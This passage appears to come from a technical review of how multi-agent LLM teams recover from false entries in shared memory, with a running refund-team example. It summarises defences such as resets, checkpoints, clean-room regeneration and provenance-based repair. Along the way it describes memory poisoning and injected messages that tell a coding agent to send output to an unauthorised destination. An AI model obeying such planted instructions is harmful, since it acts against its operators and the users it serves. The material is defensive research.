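Adding forty-five records at the end did not change the capture rate, in large part because true records lower the false share less after the agent has written many false ones. If a store holds ten records, nine of them false, adding fifteen true ones cuts the false share from 90% to 36%, and the agent then mostly retrieves true records. If the agent has already added 150 false records to that store, the same fifteen lower the false share only from 99% to 91%.

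A much larger test, with 220 runs for each schedule, produced the same order. With 45 verified records, the final false share averaged 59% of its possible maximum when the records came early and 77% when they came late. The gap between early and late was therefore real but smaller than the first capture rates suggest. The capture rate is uninformative when there are very many verified records. With 148, the false share cannot exceed 159/308, or 52%, so a run can barely count as captured whatever the agent writes, and no run was.

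If the manager wants to add correct notes to the refund store, adding them on Friday is much better than adding them a month later. Tuesday morning would have been even better, because no other entries had yet been derived from the false sentence.

### Gates and marks can strengthen the false majority

A consistency gate admits a new record only if it agrees with what the store already contains. Once most records are false, such a gate admits records that repeat the falsehood and rejects corrections. The version in this study compared each answer with the majority of the retrieved records. When one in ten starting records was false, the gate did no harm in any of the five models. When nine in ten were false, it either didn't help or made things worse in all five. In a follow-up with three models, the final share of false records averaged between 73% and 93% without the gate and above 99%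 with it.

In the refund store, this kind of gate would compare a new 30-day note with the dozen case notes that give 90 days, and reject the new note. Comparing the note with the written policy instead would avoid the problem. The researchers tested only this simple gate and do not claim that more elaborate ones fail the same way.

Provenance labels, which mark each record's origin, reduced capture in only two of the five models. They cut the copy rate sharply in some models, in one case from 80% to 22%, but raised it in others, in one case from 31% to 58%. The researchers then tried labels that tracked the truth, contradicted it or were assigned at random. With random labels, the average false share was 86%, closer to the result with misleading labels than to the midpoint between the truthful and misleading results. Labels therefore helped only when they carried information about which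 records were true.

Louck's single-agent defence, which used a program to enforce the labels, was more successful. This study left the model to interpret the labels.

### How much depends on the search and the topic

All the results above depend on picking records at random, but most deployed memories rank them by similarity to the question. With a common similarity ranking, capture fell from 53% to 3% in runs that started with one false record in ten, and rose from 93% to 100% in runs that started with nine in ten. Only two models, with ten runs each per condition, had enough data for this comparison.

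The ranking made the outcome follow the starting majority more closely. In a preliminary check, the ranking returned the same eight records at every step, whereas random picking never returned the same set twice in a row. The researchers thought this loss of variety explained the change in capture, but a further test did not support a smooth relation between variety and capture. None of the three ranking methods tested could usefully separate true from false records in these stores. The question is about a company's revenue, and both the true and the false record answer it, so similarity to the question cannot be used to tell which figure is right.

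The same is true of "30 days" and "90 days" in the refund store. Even when most notes are correct, a false note phrased like a customer's typical request could outrank the correct ones in a search, as Karunanidhi's false memories did. Experiments that retrieve notes at random would not reveal this.

The topic affected the outcome more than the choice of model did. Each run's seed, the number that fixes its random choices, also set the topic by selecting the company and the false figure. In one condition with nine seeds, all five models ended with mostly false stores on the same four topics and mostly clean stores on the other five. Running five models on the same topic was therefore close to repeating one observation, so the 45 runs carried about as much information as 12 independent ones.

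Differences between seeds appeared to account for only 2% of the variation when three seeds were used, but 69% with nine. The first estimates were therefore poor. When nine in ten records were false, Gemma ended captured in none of its first three runs but in 30 of the next 44. The main tests of the consistency gate and the provenance marks also used three seeds, although comparing two conditions on the same topics removes much of the error.

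This also makes the copy threshold less useful. When one of eight records was false, Gemma copied it 3% of the time on average, well below its 12.5% share of the records. Yet Gemma ended up captured in half of the runs that started with one false record in ten. The average probably hides topics on which it copied far more often. Simulations of Gemma based on copy rates from three topics predicted capture in about 9% of runs, but the actual figure was 68%. Copy rates from 22 topics predicted the capture rates on 22 other topics with an average error of 7 to 8 percentage points.

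A retailer that wants to know whether its agents' store of notes will recover should therefore test many different facts, such as refund periods, delivery dates and product prices, using its own search method. It should also test the whole team, because all these results come from one agent. Four agents that read and write the same notes might reinforce an error faster, or they might correct one another if some of them read the policy.

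### Stores that replace or discard entries

The arithmetic changes when new entries can replace old ones. *RoMeRL* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory for single agents that keeps four slots for each task and updates or replaces their contents. If each update turns a correct slot false with a probability of at most a, and a false slot correct with a probability of at least b, the expected share of false slots in the long run is at most a/(a + b). If a is 2% and b is 8%, this upper bound is 20%, however many slots were false at the start.

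This bound is theoretical, and it is reliable only if the two probabilities are accurate. If agents copy errors from one entry to the next, a is likely to rise and b to fall as the store gets worse, and the worst-case values may give a limit close to 100%. Replacement can also erase the last true entry, which cannot happen in an append-only store.

Feedback from finished tasks may not remove the false entries either. Yang and colleagues point out that when a task succeeds, such systems usually credit every memory the agent retrieved, including those that contributed nothing. In the refund team, the 90-day sentence would get credit every time a claim within 30 days went smoothly.

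Another approach keeps a log of what the agent did but not the lessons it drew. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, describe how a wrong rule can return after someone deletes it. The agent acts on the rule, the log records those actions, and the agent later infers the same rule from the log. Their single-agent system writes guidance for each task from the logs when it is useful, then discards it. It had the highest success rate in seven of nine model and benchmark combinations. However, they measured success on new tasks, not recovery from planted errors. The logs can also still carry the effects of a wrong rule into later guidance.

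Corrupted skills can also keep spreading after someone withdraws their source. *EVOMAL* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) found this with three of six models.

### Corrections that arrive late

If the store is unlikely to recover without help, someone has to correct it, and the correction takes time to arrive. Itkin (2026), in *Delayed Verification in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, studied what this delay can do to a team. In Itkin's mathematical model, agents hold numerical estimates, move them towards their neighbours' estimates, and receive corrections based on how wrong they were some rounds earlier. Leaving out the influence of neighbours, the error e follows

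e(t + 1) = e(t) − β × e(t − δ)

where t is the round, δ is the delay in rounds, and β is the fraction of the old error that the correction removes.

Suppose a warehouse holds 1,000 parcels, the agents have long believed it holds 1,060, and each correction removes the full error from two rounds earlier. The first correction brings the estimate to 1,000. The next two still subtract the old error of 60, so the estimate falls to 940 and then 880. Later corrections raise it to 1,060 after six rounds and 1,180 after seven. The swings keep growing because each correction is based on an out-of-date error.

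The error dies out only if the correction strength β is below 2 sin(π/(4δ + 2)), where δ is the verifier's delay in rounds. This limit falls as the delay grows, so a slower verifier has to make weaker corrections. The limit is 1 for a delay of one round, about 0.62 for two and about 0.28 for five.

Itkin tested the effect with teams of language-model agents that estimated eight numerical quantities. A program that knew the true values calculated corrections of half the error, and Itkin prompted the agents to follow them. In five of the six models, the estimates were clearly more variable when the corrections used errors from five rounds earlier instead of current errors. Because the program imposed the correction rule, the result shows that the rule's instability can carry over to the agents' estimates, but not that ordinary fact-checking behaves the same way.

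An earlier version of *Delayed Verification Destabilizes Multi-Agent LLM Belief* (2026) concluded that the swings disappear when agents answer factual questions with access to evidence. The revised version drops that conclusion. In a new test with 400 factual questions, three agents discussed each question with four fixed participants that always gave wrong answers, and a verifier responded either at once or five rounds late. The agents declined to answer in 12 to 27% of cases, leaving too many missing answers to tell whether the delay made their answers more or less variable. It is therefore still unknown how delay affects a team that is correcting facts.

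The refund period is a fixed rule, so the agents' answers would not swing above and below it as estimates of a quantity can. But a late correction could still delete accurate notes. If a reviewer lists false notes on Monday and a program deletes them on Thursday, some may have been corrected by then, so the program should reread each note before deleting it.

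## Resetting the whole team to an earlier or clean state

Correcting a store note by note is slow, and late corrections can cause further damage. A reset replaces the state of every agent in one operation. The refund team's manager could do this on Friday in any of three ways.

| Reset | What the agents restart with | What the team loses | What has to be sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full wipe | System prompts and the written policy | Every open case, note and skill | Model weights, harness and policy |
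| Return to a checkpoint | Everything the harness saved on Sunday night | All work since Sunday | The same, plus the checkpoint |
| Rebuild from approved inputs | New contexts made from the policy, the customers' original emails, and the carrier's and bank's records | Anything with no approved source, such as a promise made by phone | The same as for a wipe, plus those sources |

A full wipe removes every copy of the 90-day rule without anyone having to find them, but it also erases the records of all half-finished cases. Sunday's checkpoint doesn't contain the rule because the false entry appeared on Monday night, but the manager has to work out when the entry appeared before choosing a checkpoint. Rebuilding keeps more of the week's work but takes more model calls. In their survey of agents with lasting memory, Ding and colleagues call rollback the rarest capability, so a retailer may have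 to build much of this itself.

### Why the agents have to go back together

Suppose each agent saves its own checkpoint whenever convenient. At 10:00 the agent that decides claims saves its state with a claim still open. At 10:05 it approves the claim and messages the payment agent. At 10:10 the payment agent saves its state, which shows the approval but no payment yet. Then the server crashes, and the harness restores both checkpoints.

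The payment agent now holds an approval that the deciding agent's restored state has no record of. If the deciding agent reviews the claim again and refuses it, the payment agent may pay anyway. If the deciding agent approves the claim again, the payment agent has two approvals for one refund.

If the two times are swapped, the deciding agent's state records the approval as sent, but the payment agent has never received it. Saving messages in transit along with the agents' states solves this problem. There is no similar fix for a message recorded as received but never sent, so a set of checkpoints is consistent only if it contains no such message.

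The harness could return the payment agent to an even earlier checkpoint, from before 10:05. But the payment agent may have written to the record-keeping agent since that checkpoint, in which case that agent has to go back too. With unlucky timing, each rollback forces another until the whole team is back at its starting state, which researchers call the domino effect.

Chandy and Lamport (1985), in *Distributed snapshots*, showed how to save a consistent set of states while a system keeps running. Their method assumes that no message gets lost and that messages from one machine to another arrive in the order sent. Applied to agents, it works as follows:

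1. One agent's harness saves the agent's state and at once sends a marker, a special message, to every agent it can write to, ahead of any further messages.
2. When an agent's first marker arrives, its harness saves the agent's state and sends markers on in the same way.
3. From then on, the harness also saves the ordinary messages that arrive from each other agent, until that agent's marker arrives. These messages were in transit.
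4. The snapshot is complete when every agent has received a marker from every agent that can write to it.

In the example, the deciding agent's harness saves at 10:00 and sends its marker. The approval follows the marker, so the payment agent's harness saves before the approval arrives, and neither saved state contains it. The combined snapshot may not match the team's actual state at any single moment, but it is a state the team could have been in. The shared store must also take part in the snapshot, because an agent that reads another agent's note has in effect received a message from that agent.

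A consistent snapshot can still be full of errors. One taken on Wednesday would save the 90-day rule with everything else.

Existing tools for agents often save less than a full snapshot. *Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts 12 checkpoint systems by what they restore. Some restore the framework's records, such as messages and pending steps. Others restore the files an agent works on, or a whole virtual machine with its running programs. Some let the user restore files and conversation separately, so a rollback can combine pieces that never existed together. For example, the refund summary might return to Monday's unchecked version while the record still shows that an agent checked it on Thursday.

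*AgentRewind* (2026) restores a single agent's context and working environment together. It also gives the agent information from its earlier attempts, so that the agent can avoid repeating a failed one. This would need care after a memory attack, because the information comes from the state that the reset is supposed to discard.

### Spreading a reset through a running team

The simplest way to reset a team is to stop all the agents, restore them to a chosen state and restart them. *Multitolerance in Distributed Reset* (Kulkarni and Arora, 1998) defines a reset more loosely, because freezing a whole distributed system may be impractical. Machines may keep working during the reset as long as the system ends up in a state it could have reached from the chosen one. The machine that started the reset must also eventually detect that it is complete.

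Katz and Perry designed the first widely cited general method. The system repeatedly takes a snapshot of itself, tests the snapshot and resets everything if the test fails. This works for almost any algorithm that can be made self-stabilizing. Devismes and Johnen (2019), in *Self-Stabilizing Distributed Cooperative Reset*, regard the method as a demonstration of what is feasible, since it needs a great deal of time and memory.

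In *Self-stabilization by local checking and correction*, Awerbuch, Patt-Shamir and Varghese (1991) avoided the central test by having neighbouring machines check their states against each other. For some problems, pairs of neighbours can also repair the inconsistencies they find, but for others a repair creates a new inconsistency with another neighbour, and the corrections can spread through the whole network. Tree-shaped networks are easier to stabilize. In *Self-Stabilization by Tree Correction*, Varghese, Arora and Gouda (1997) proved that any protocol can be stabilized efficiently on a tree if neighbours can detect its errors.

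*Distributed reset* (Arora and Gouda, 1994) describes a reset that designers can add to any distributed system. The machines first elect a leader and arrange themselves in a tree beneath it. A machine that wants a reset sends a request up the tree. The leader then resets itself, raises its session number by one and passes the order down, and each machine below does the same. Finally, confirmations travel back up from the bottom of the tree. Machines exchange ordinary messages only if their session numbers match, so a machine that has reset cannot take in old data from one that has not.

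The refund team's harness could use session numbers in the same way. It would put the current number on every message and store entry, and reject anything with an older number. The harness has to do this itself, because sending an agent a message to forget the 90-day rule leaves the rule in its context and adds a second mention of it.

Kulkarni and Arora call a reset premature if it finishes without resetting every machine that was running throughout. Their protocol never finishes a reset prematurely when machines only stop and restart. After arbitrary memory corruption, it may do so for a while, because the corruption can make the reset look complete already. In the refund team, the record-keeping agent works mostly at night. If the manager resets the team in the afternoon and misses that agent's saved notes, the next daily summary could bring back the 90-day rule.

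Later designs made resets faster. In Devismes and Johnen's design, any machine that finds an inconsistency can start a reset, and resets that meet are coordinated to avoid repeated work. A network of n machines reaches a consistent state in at most 3n rounds, or 21 for a team of seven. But a reset starts only when a check fails. If every refund agent has read the 90-day rule, the agents find no inconsistency when they compare themselves with their neighbours, so no reset starts.

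### Refreshing agents on a timetable

Castro and Liskov's *Proactive Recovery in a Byzantine-Fault-Tolerant System* describes a system that runs several copies of one service, called replicas, and restores each one regularly whether or not anything seems wrong. It doesn't wait for signs of a problem because a machine under an attacker's control may behave properly until the attacker has enough machines to do harm. A hardware timer interrupts the replica and hands control to a small recovery program in read-only memory. The replica gets new cryptographic keys, so an attacker who learned the old ones can no longer impersonate it. It then compares fingerprints of its data with those of the other replicas and fetches only the parts that are damaged or out of date.

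With 3f + 1 replicas, the service stays correct as long as no more than f of them become faulty within a period called the window of vulnerability:

T_v = 2T_k + T_r

T_k is the longest time between key changes, and T_r is the longest time from a replica's failure to its recovery. If keys change every minute and replicas recover within eight minutes of failing, the window is ten minutes. Any number of replicas may fail over the life of the system. Castro and Liskov stagger the recoveries so that at most f replicas recover at once, and they found that windows of 2 to 10 minutes hardly slowed the service.

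The same arithmetic can be applied to a team of seven interchangeable agents, where f is 2. Suppose 2% of the clean agents become corrupted each hour, and the harness discards and rebuilds each agent's context every seven hours. An agent whose last refresh was t hours ago is corrupted with probability 1 − e^(−0.02t). Averaged over the seven hours, this is

1 − (1 − e^(−0.14)) / 0.14 ≈ 6.7%

If the corruptions are independent and the refresh times are unrelated, more than two of the seven agents are corrupted at once about 0.9% of the time. Refreshing the agents in turn, one every hour, lowers this to about 0.8%, and refreshing all seven together raises it to about 1.5%. Without any refreshing, half the agents would be corrupted after 35 hours.

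The calculation no longer holds if corruption arrives through a store that all seven agents share. Suppose the store is corrupted at the same rate of 2% an hour, and the harness restores it along with the agents every seven hours. The store is then corrupted 6.7% of the time, and during that time all seven agents can read the false entry. The chance that more than two are misled at once rises from 0.9% to as much as 6.7%. If the harness refreshes the agents but not the store, the store has only about a 3.5% chance of still being clean after a week, and once it is corrupted, every refreshed agent can pick up the false entry again in its next search.

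Castro and Liskov point out that replication helps little when failures are strongly correlated. They suggest giving the replicas different operating systems, administrators and versions of the service software. Agents could similarly use different models and separate memories, though this would lose some of the convenience of a shared store.

Their method also requires replicas to be deterministic, which agents are not. Identical states and requests must always produce identical results, so that a difference in fingerprints means something is missing or wrong. Two refund agents can record the same correct decision in different words, and the fingerprints of their notes will not match.

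### Rebuilding contexts from approved inputs

A refreshed agent still needs a context to work from. Clean-room regeneration builds a new one using only a short list of approved inputs, so nobody has to recognise each piece of hostile text. Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested this method in *Policy-Backed Selective Regeneration under Tainted Inter-Agent Communication*, using teams in which one or more agents sent messages to an agent that wrote code. An attacker had added an instruction to the messages, such as to send the result to an unauthorised destination.

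1. Before reading any message from another agent, a program works out which effects the code may have. It uses only the user's task, the platform's own records and the policy.
2. The coding agent writes its code. A checker outside the model lists the code's effects and blocks the code if it fails its tests or does anything unauthorised.
3. After a block, the system discards the message, the rejected code and anything it has recorded as derived from them.
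4. The system extracts factual claims from the message and keeps those that match the platform's records. It copies the values from the records, never from the message.
5. The coding agent tries again with the task, the list of allowed effects, the verified claims and a short label for the reason its first attempt failed. The same checker examines the new code.

The table shows how often the team produced working code with no unauthorised effects when one agent sent the message and each method had at most two attempts. The first four result columns come from 164 standard programming tasks that the coding agent could solve without the message. The last two come from 200 attacked trials in which the message held a detail the agent needed.

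| Model | Retry with the old context | Message dropped | Task only | Clean room | Detail needed: message dropped | Detail needed: clean room |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.6% | 84.1% | 85.4% | 82.9% | 18.5% | 63.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0% | 71.3% | 72.0% | 70.1% | 32.0% | 55.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 0% | 30.5% | 34.8% | 38.4% | 14.5% | 20.5% |

Retrying almost never worked while the hostile message and the rejected code were still in the agent's context. On the standard tasks, most of the improvement came from removing that text, and for the two Qwen models, a retry with only the task in context did slightly better than the full method. On tasks where the agent needed information from the message, the improvement came from checking and keeping claims. The gain on those tasks was smaller when several agents sent messages, and only two percentage points for Mistral-7B.

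Xu and colleagues stored the missing detail in the platform's records in every such test. The results therefore show what happens when a trusted copy exists, but a refund agent would often have none. The attacker also could not change the records, the policy or the checker. The proof that released code has only permitted effects assumes that the checker finds every possible effect. The checker caught all 5,000 attacks in one test set and flagged none of 500 harmless programs, but those attacks came from only ten families.

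They also ran the method on AgentDojo, a benchmark that exposes single tool-using agents to hostile instructions. The agent safely completed 1,607 of 2,240 attacked tasks with the method and none without a defence. But the undefended agent completed only 9 of 120 tasks even when it wasn't attacked, so this comparison probably exaggerates the benefit. None of the experiments began with a long-lived store full of false entries, which is the refund team's problem.

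### Rolling back beliefs together with actions

*Replicating Belief, Not Bits* (He and Yu, 2026) gives the example of an agent that manages cloud servers. The agent briefly loses its network connection and concludes that Database-3 has crashed, so it shuts the database down and notes that traffic should go to Database-1. An operator notices the mistake and restores the database, but the agent's memory still has Database-3 recorded as crashed, so the agent shuts it down again.

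Epistemic State Replication, their design for avoiding this, splits each agent's state into an evidence log and a belief lineage. The evidence log holds observations and completed actions, is the same for every agent, and only ever grows. The belief lineage holds the agent's conclusions, each linked to the evidence and earlier conclusions behind it. When an operator reverses the action, the system also deactivates the false conclusion and everything that depended on it. If a deactivated conclusion had other support, a model tries to derive it again from what remains.

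The agents' notes need only be close enough in meaning to permit compatible actions. He and Yu prove a limit on the expected disagreement between two agents. If each exchange shrinks their disagreement to a fraction γ of its previous size, and errors add at most δ on average, the expected disagreement eventually stays at or below δ/(1 − γ). With γ at 0.8 and δ at 0.02, the limit is 0.1. He and Yu call the shrinking assumption strong and do not expect it to hold for language models in general. The limit also applies only to disagreement, so two agents that share a false belief still satisfy it.

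The evidence for the design is thin. He and Yu simulated a team of five agents that managed 100 cloud services, and caused network faults that made working databases look dead. The agents made an average of 6.4 further mistakes per fault when only their actions were reversed, compared with 0.15 when their beliefs were rolled back too. Both figures come from a single recorded run. He and Yu did not keep the prompts, model settings or fault rates, and they present the result as a sign that the design is feasible. Their proof that no active belief still rests on the false one assumes that the links between beliefs are complete and correct. The rollback also begins only after someone has identified the false belief.

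### Payments, emails and other effects outside the team

A reset does not undo payments the team has sent through the bank or emails it has sent to customers. The agents may also repeat those actions, because an agent restored from a checkpoint has no record of what it did after that checkpoint. Banks use reference numbers to detect repeated requests. If a program crashes and sends the same payment again with the same number, the bank ignores the second request.

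*ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) showed that this protection fails when a language model writes the request. In the experiment, a single agent made a payment through a simulated bank and was then restored to a checkpoint from just before the payment. The agent invented a new reference number, and the bank accepted the request as a new transaction. This happened in all 10 trials with a restore and in none of the 10 without one. Always picking the model's most probable output would not reliably prevent it, because small rounding differences in the hardware can change the text.

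Restoring an agent to an earlier state can also bring back one-time approvals it has already used. In both attempts, a restored agent reused such an approval because the server checked only that the approval was genuine. A server that kept a list of used approvals rejected every reuse.

Zheng and colleagues propose keeping a log of irreversible actions outside the agent. After a restore, a second model would compare each new request with the log. It would return the recorded answer for a request that matched an old one, and block a request that differed in substance until someone approved it as a new action. They have not built this, and the second model could misjudge a request. The refund team has a simpler option, since no case should have two payments. The harness can generate the reference number from the case number, and the bank will then reject a second payment even if the agent words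 its request differently.

Effects that have already happened need compensating actions, which are new actions that offset earlier ones without erasing them, such as asking a customer to return a refund or sending a second email to correct the first. The customer may already have spent the money, and may be angry at being asked to return it. Some compensations fail or cost more than the mistake, and then the company has to write off the loss. Reversing agents' actions is already common. Wu and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of businesses in which 79% of respondents had reversed something an agent did.

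To compensate for the wrong refunds, the manager needs a list of them. If that list is in the shared store, restoring Sunday's checkpoint deletes it but leaves the money with the customers. The reset therefore has to leave the record of outside actions intact, and a program should compare that record with the bank's before the agents resume.

### Lost work and corrupted checkpoints

Returning to Sunday's checkpoint also discards four days of mostly correct work. The team can recover part of it by processing the week's customer emails again, with payments blocked for cases the bank has already settled. But if the 90-day rule came from one of those emails, an agent may save it to memory again. The team therefore has to find the source or fix how entries get into memory before it replays anything.

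Restoring a checkpoint helps only if it was saved before the corruption began, and the corruption may be older than every checkpoint the team has kept. Hermes, one of the agent systems in the study by Wu and colleagues, keeps at most 20 checkpoints per project by default. If it saves one each night, they cover less than three weeks. The longest silent failure in Wu's study of a personal assistant lasted 60 days.

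If the team has kept all 60 nightly checkpoints, the manager can find the last clean one with about six tests, by checking the middle one and halving the range each time. This works only if the test recognises the corruption and the corruption persists in every later checkpoint. Even then, the reset can delete far more true entries than false ones. If the agents write 200 entries a day and two of them are false, going back 60 days removes 120 false entries and 11,880 true ones.

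## Removing corrupted entries and the conclusions built on them

A rollback that deletes 99 true entries for every false one is a last resort. If the retailer can find the false entries, it can remove those and keep the rest. For the refund team, this selective repair has to cover the 90-day sentence, the dozen case notes that cite it and every summary that repeats it. It takes five steps:

1. Find the corrupted entry and any copies of it, and stop searches from returning them.
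2. Follow the provenance records forward to list every descendant.
3. Withdraw the descendants so that no agent uses them during the repair.
4. Work out each withdrawn conclusion again from sound sources, starting with the entries closest to the original error, and store the new result.
5. Record what the repair could not undo.

For example, a case note may read "Approved, request within 90 days". In step 4, a program or an agent looks up the dates and applies the written policy. If the customer asked on day 20, the approval stands and only its reason changes. If the customer asked on day 60, the claim should have failed, so the new note records a refusal and the refund goes on the list of wrong payments.

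Research on selective repair mostly starts at step 2, with an entry that someone has already identified as bad.

### Different repairs for different kinds of entry

*MemTX* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a procedure for repairing a store that several agents write to. In its running example, a support agent looks up an order and records that it qualifies for a refund. Each record in the store has a type, a source, a period of validity, a list of who may read it and links to the records it came from. When someone retracts a record, a program follows these links to find every record derived from it, directly or indirectly, and treats each one according to its type.

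| Type of descendant | What MemTX does | Example from the refund team |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | Revokes it for good | "This claim is in time" |
| Summary, profile, index entry or shared copy | Quarantines it until someone rebuilds it from the surviving sources | Tuesday's daily summary |
| Reversible action | Logs that someone has to compensate for it | A hold on a customer's account |
| Irreversible action | Logs it as a leaked effect | A refund the bank has paid |

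If the lookup for order 841 returned a wrong result, MemTX revokes the belief that the order qualifies for a refund, quarantines the customer profile that repeats it, and flags the refund if an agent has already paid it. Quarantining summaries instead of revoking them makes sense because a daily summary may contain one false claim and thirty true ones.

MemTX logs that an action needs reversing, but someone else has to reverse it and rebuild the affected conclusions. It also gives each tool a fixed label, reversible or irreversible, although a retailer can often cancel a refund until the bank settles it. In two scripted tests with long chains of derived records, MemTX deactivated everything it should have, but each run ended before anything had rebuilt the final conclusion.

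To check the design, the researchers generated 5.5 million states of a small version with four records and three simultaneous transactions. No active record rested on a revoked one in any of these states. Earlier checking had found a bug that let some descendants stay active after the records they rested on were revoked, which the researchers fixed. They also ran 24 refund episodes with each of five models. Of the nine methods tested, only MemTX had no irreversible actions based on a wrong value with any model. In a wider set of 90 cases, many with several writers, switching off the repair of descendants lowered task success by about 11 percentage points.

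All of this depends on the links between entries. In one group of harder tests, an agent copied private information into a shared summary without declaring where it came from, then acted on the summary. All nine methods failed every case with every model. The same could easily happen in the refund store. An agent might read the 90-day sentence and write "Ms Ortiz has until 14 June" without mentioning the rule, so no link would lead to that note when the manager retracted the rule.

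The harness could add the links itself by linking each new entry to everything in the agent's context at the time. That would catch the note about Ms Ortiz, but it would also link the note to many unrelated entries.

### Which descendants are actually wrong

Whether extra links matter depends on how many descendants need repair. Chae, Luo and colleagues (2026) studied this in *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?*, using a single agent acting as a supply-chain assistant. In each of 50 runs, the agent received 24 facts about invented companies, ports and factories, six of them false. It answered yes-or-no questions by applying a stated rule to the facts, and stored its answers for use in later questions. Twenty steps after each fact arrived, a program checked it and corrected it if it was false.

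After the researchers corrected the false fact, the agent answered 90.7% of later questions correctly if a conclusion drawn from that fact stayed in memory, and 99.6% if they removed the conclusion too. Replacing the conclusion with an unrelated one of the same length gave 99.1%, so the harm came from the conclusion's content.

Yet only about a quarter of the conclusions derived from a corrected fact were wrong. The others had used the fact but were the same with the original or the corrected version.

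A second model then listed the memories that supported each stored conclusion. Repair along these links reached 68% of all descendants when there was one level of conclusions and only about half when there were five, but at every depth it reached 95 to 100% of the descendants that were wrong. Which links the model listed mattered more than how many. When the researchers drew links at random, keeping the same number of correct and incorrect links at each conclusion, repair reached only about two thirds of the wrong descendants.

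#### Certificates and the rule "A or B"

Chae and colleagues explain the result using certificates. A certificate is a set of inputs whose values guarantee the conclusion whatever the other inputs are. Say the retailer owes a refund if the request was in time (A) or the parcel arrived damaged (B). The memory store holds both A and B as true, so an agent has concluded that a refund is due. Either fact alone is a certificate for that conclusion.

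If the store links the conclusion only to B, correcting A triggers no repair, and none is needed because the damage still justifies the refund. If the store links it only to A, correcting A triggers a repair. The agent looks at both facts again, reaches the same answer and now links it to B. If B later turns out to be false too, the repair reaches the conclusion and changes it.

A more obvious rule links a conclusion to an input only if changing that input alone would have changed the conclusion. When A and B are both true, changing just one would not change the conclusion, so the store records no links. After both facts are corrected, no repair reaches "refund due", and it stays in the store. In the experiment, links chosen this way missed 15 to 17% of the wrong conclusions.

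Some rules have no small certificate. A true "A and B" depends on both facts, and a sum depends on every number in it, so the store has to keep all the links for these rules.

#### When the repair provably works

Chae and colleagues prove that the stored conclusions stay consistent with the source facts through any sequence of corrections, including several at once, under these conditions:

- The links between inputs and conclusions form no loops, and neither they nor the rules change.
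- Each rule always gives the same output for the same inputs.
- The agent applied the rule correctly whenever it wrote a conclusion.
- The recorded links for each conclusion include a certificate.
- Each correction withdraws every conclusion that the links reach. The agent then works these out again in order, using the current values of all the inputs, even those without a link, and records a new certificate.

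The proof shows that after a correction, each conclusion is consistent with the facts in the store. If the repair did not reach a conclusion, nothing in its certificate has changed, so the certificate still forces the same answer. Otherwise, the agent has just derived the conclusion from up-to-date inputs. However, a false fact that nobody has corrected still produces false conclusions.

The supply-chain agent nearly met these conditions. One of the two models applied the rules correctly 99% of the time, and the other always did. The model that recorded the links left out a certificate for 5 of more than 4,100 correct conclusions, and none of those omissions caused a repair to fail.

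A refund team would be much further away, because its agents write reasons in prose, without a fixed rule that gives the same output each time. A daily summary with thirty claims needs links to the support for all thirty, so correcting one of them withdraws the whole summary. Storing each claim as its own entry would avoid this. Chae and colleagues leave both free-form summaries and memory shared between agents to future work.

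The savings also disappear when each fact leads directly to the next. On a public set of questions that the agent had to answer through chains of lookups, 94 to 100% of the affected conclusions changed after a correction, so almost all of them needed repair. In one test, keeping an outdated link in such a chain lowered accuracy from 92% to 55%.

For the retailer, missing links are worse than extra ones. When Chae and colleagues deleted a tenth of the true links, repair missed about 15% of the wrong conclusions. When they added enough false links to make up a third of the total, repair missed none, although the agent had to rework 18 conclusions per run instead of 10. Asking a model to choose the links used about 100,000 tokens per run and saved only about 2,500 tokens of repair. Linking each entry to its whole context is probably the safer default, at least while the store is small.

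### Removal without rebuilding

The easiest shortcut is to skip step 4 and just delete the descendants. Chae and colleagues also tested this. With one model, the agent made 0.71 errors per run in the final questions when the descendants were deleted, 0.53 with no repair, and 0.02 when the repair worked the conclusions out again. The results for the second model fell in the same order. The uncertainty ranges for deletion and no repair overlap, so deletion may not be worse than no repair, but it clearly did not help. This is probably because later questions needed the missing conclusions, and the agent had instructions to make its best guess when something was missing.

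To rebuild a conclusion, the agent must also retrieve the facts behind it. When searches missed a quarter of the facts a rule required, the agent made 1.5 to 1.8 errors per run, even with a complete record of the links.

*From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compares several repair methods on 150 failed tasks in shopping, travel and customer support, again with a single agent. Each method received a list of the faulty memories. The paper's own method traces the claims, plans and tool calls that depended on those memories, keeps any that have independent support, and reruns only the affected steps that influence the answer.

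| Repair | Failed answers put right | Of those, failed again on the repaired memory | Model calls per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the memories the agent had retrieved | 34.0% | 43.1% | 4.1 |
| Clear the whole memory | 40.7% | 19.7% | 4.0 |
| Let a model judge what to repair | 77.3% | 12.1% | 9.8 |
| Trace, then rerun selected steps | 85.3% | 26.6% | 5.7 |
| Trace, then rerun every step possible | 84.0% | 7.1% | 24.0 |

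Deleting memories corrected only about a third of the answers. Rerunning selected steps did far better, but more than a quarter of the repaired failures came back when the researchers repeated the customer's last request with the repaired memory. Rerunning everything reduced this to 7% but took four times as many model calls. Failures caused by outdated facts came back most often, in 78% of the cases that rerunning selected steps had fixed. A retailer that checks only whether the agent now gives the right answer would miss these failures.

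The test for independent support is also lenient, because it keeps a conclusion if just one of its sources is sound, even when that source supports only part of it. A refund approval that cites the 90-day rule and the customer's delivery date would pass because the date is genuine. In the main experiment, 141 of the 143 suspect derived memories passed and the repair quarantined none, so the experiment hardly tested the removal of derived memories. Chae and colleagues tried a version of this test on their supply-chain agent, where every conclusion had at least two inputs. The repair reworked no conclusions, and the agent made as many errors as it did without repair.

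A repair can also combine methods. *Selective Revocation and Replay* (Uyar) describes a single-agent system that revokes entries derived from a suspicious one and replays the affected writes where that is sound. Otherwise, it returns to a checkpoint.

### Skills written with the help of bad skills

An agent that writes its own skills uses the old ones as reference, so a mistake in one skill can reappear in others that never mention it. In *When Self-Evolution Backfires*, Shang, Xu and colleagues (2026) followed a single agent through five rounds of 50 difficult command-line tasks. After each round, a model turned the agent's finished work into written skills. In one version of the experiment, every new skill went into the agent's pool, and in the other, a skill had to pass several checks first.

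| Round | Skills without checks | Tasks solved | Skills with checks | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35 | 48% | 5 | 52% |
| 2 | 68 | 60% | 15 | 58% |
| 3 | 105 | 62% | 25 | 62% |
| 4 | 141 | 52% | 30 | 68% |
| 5 | 179 | 50% | 37 | 72% |

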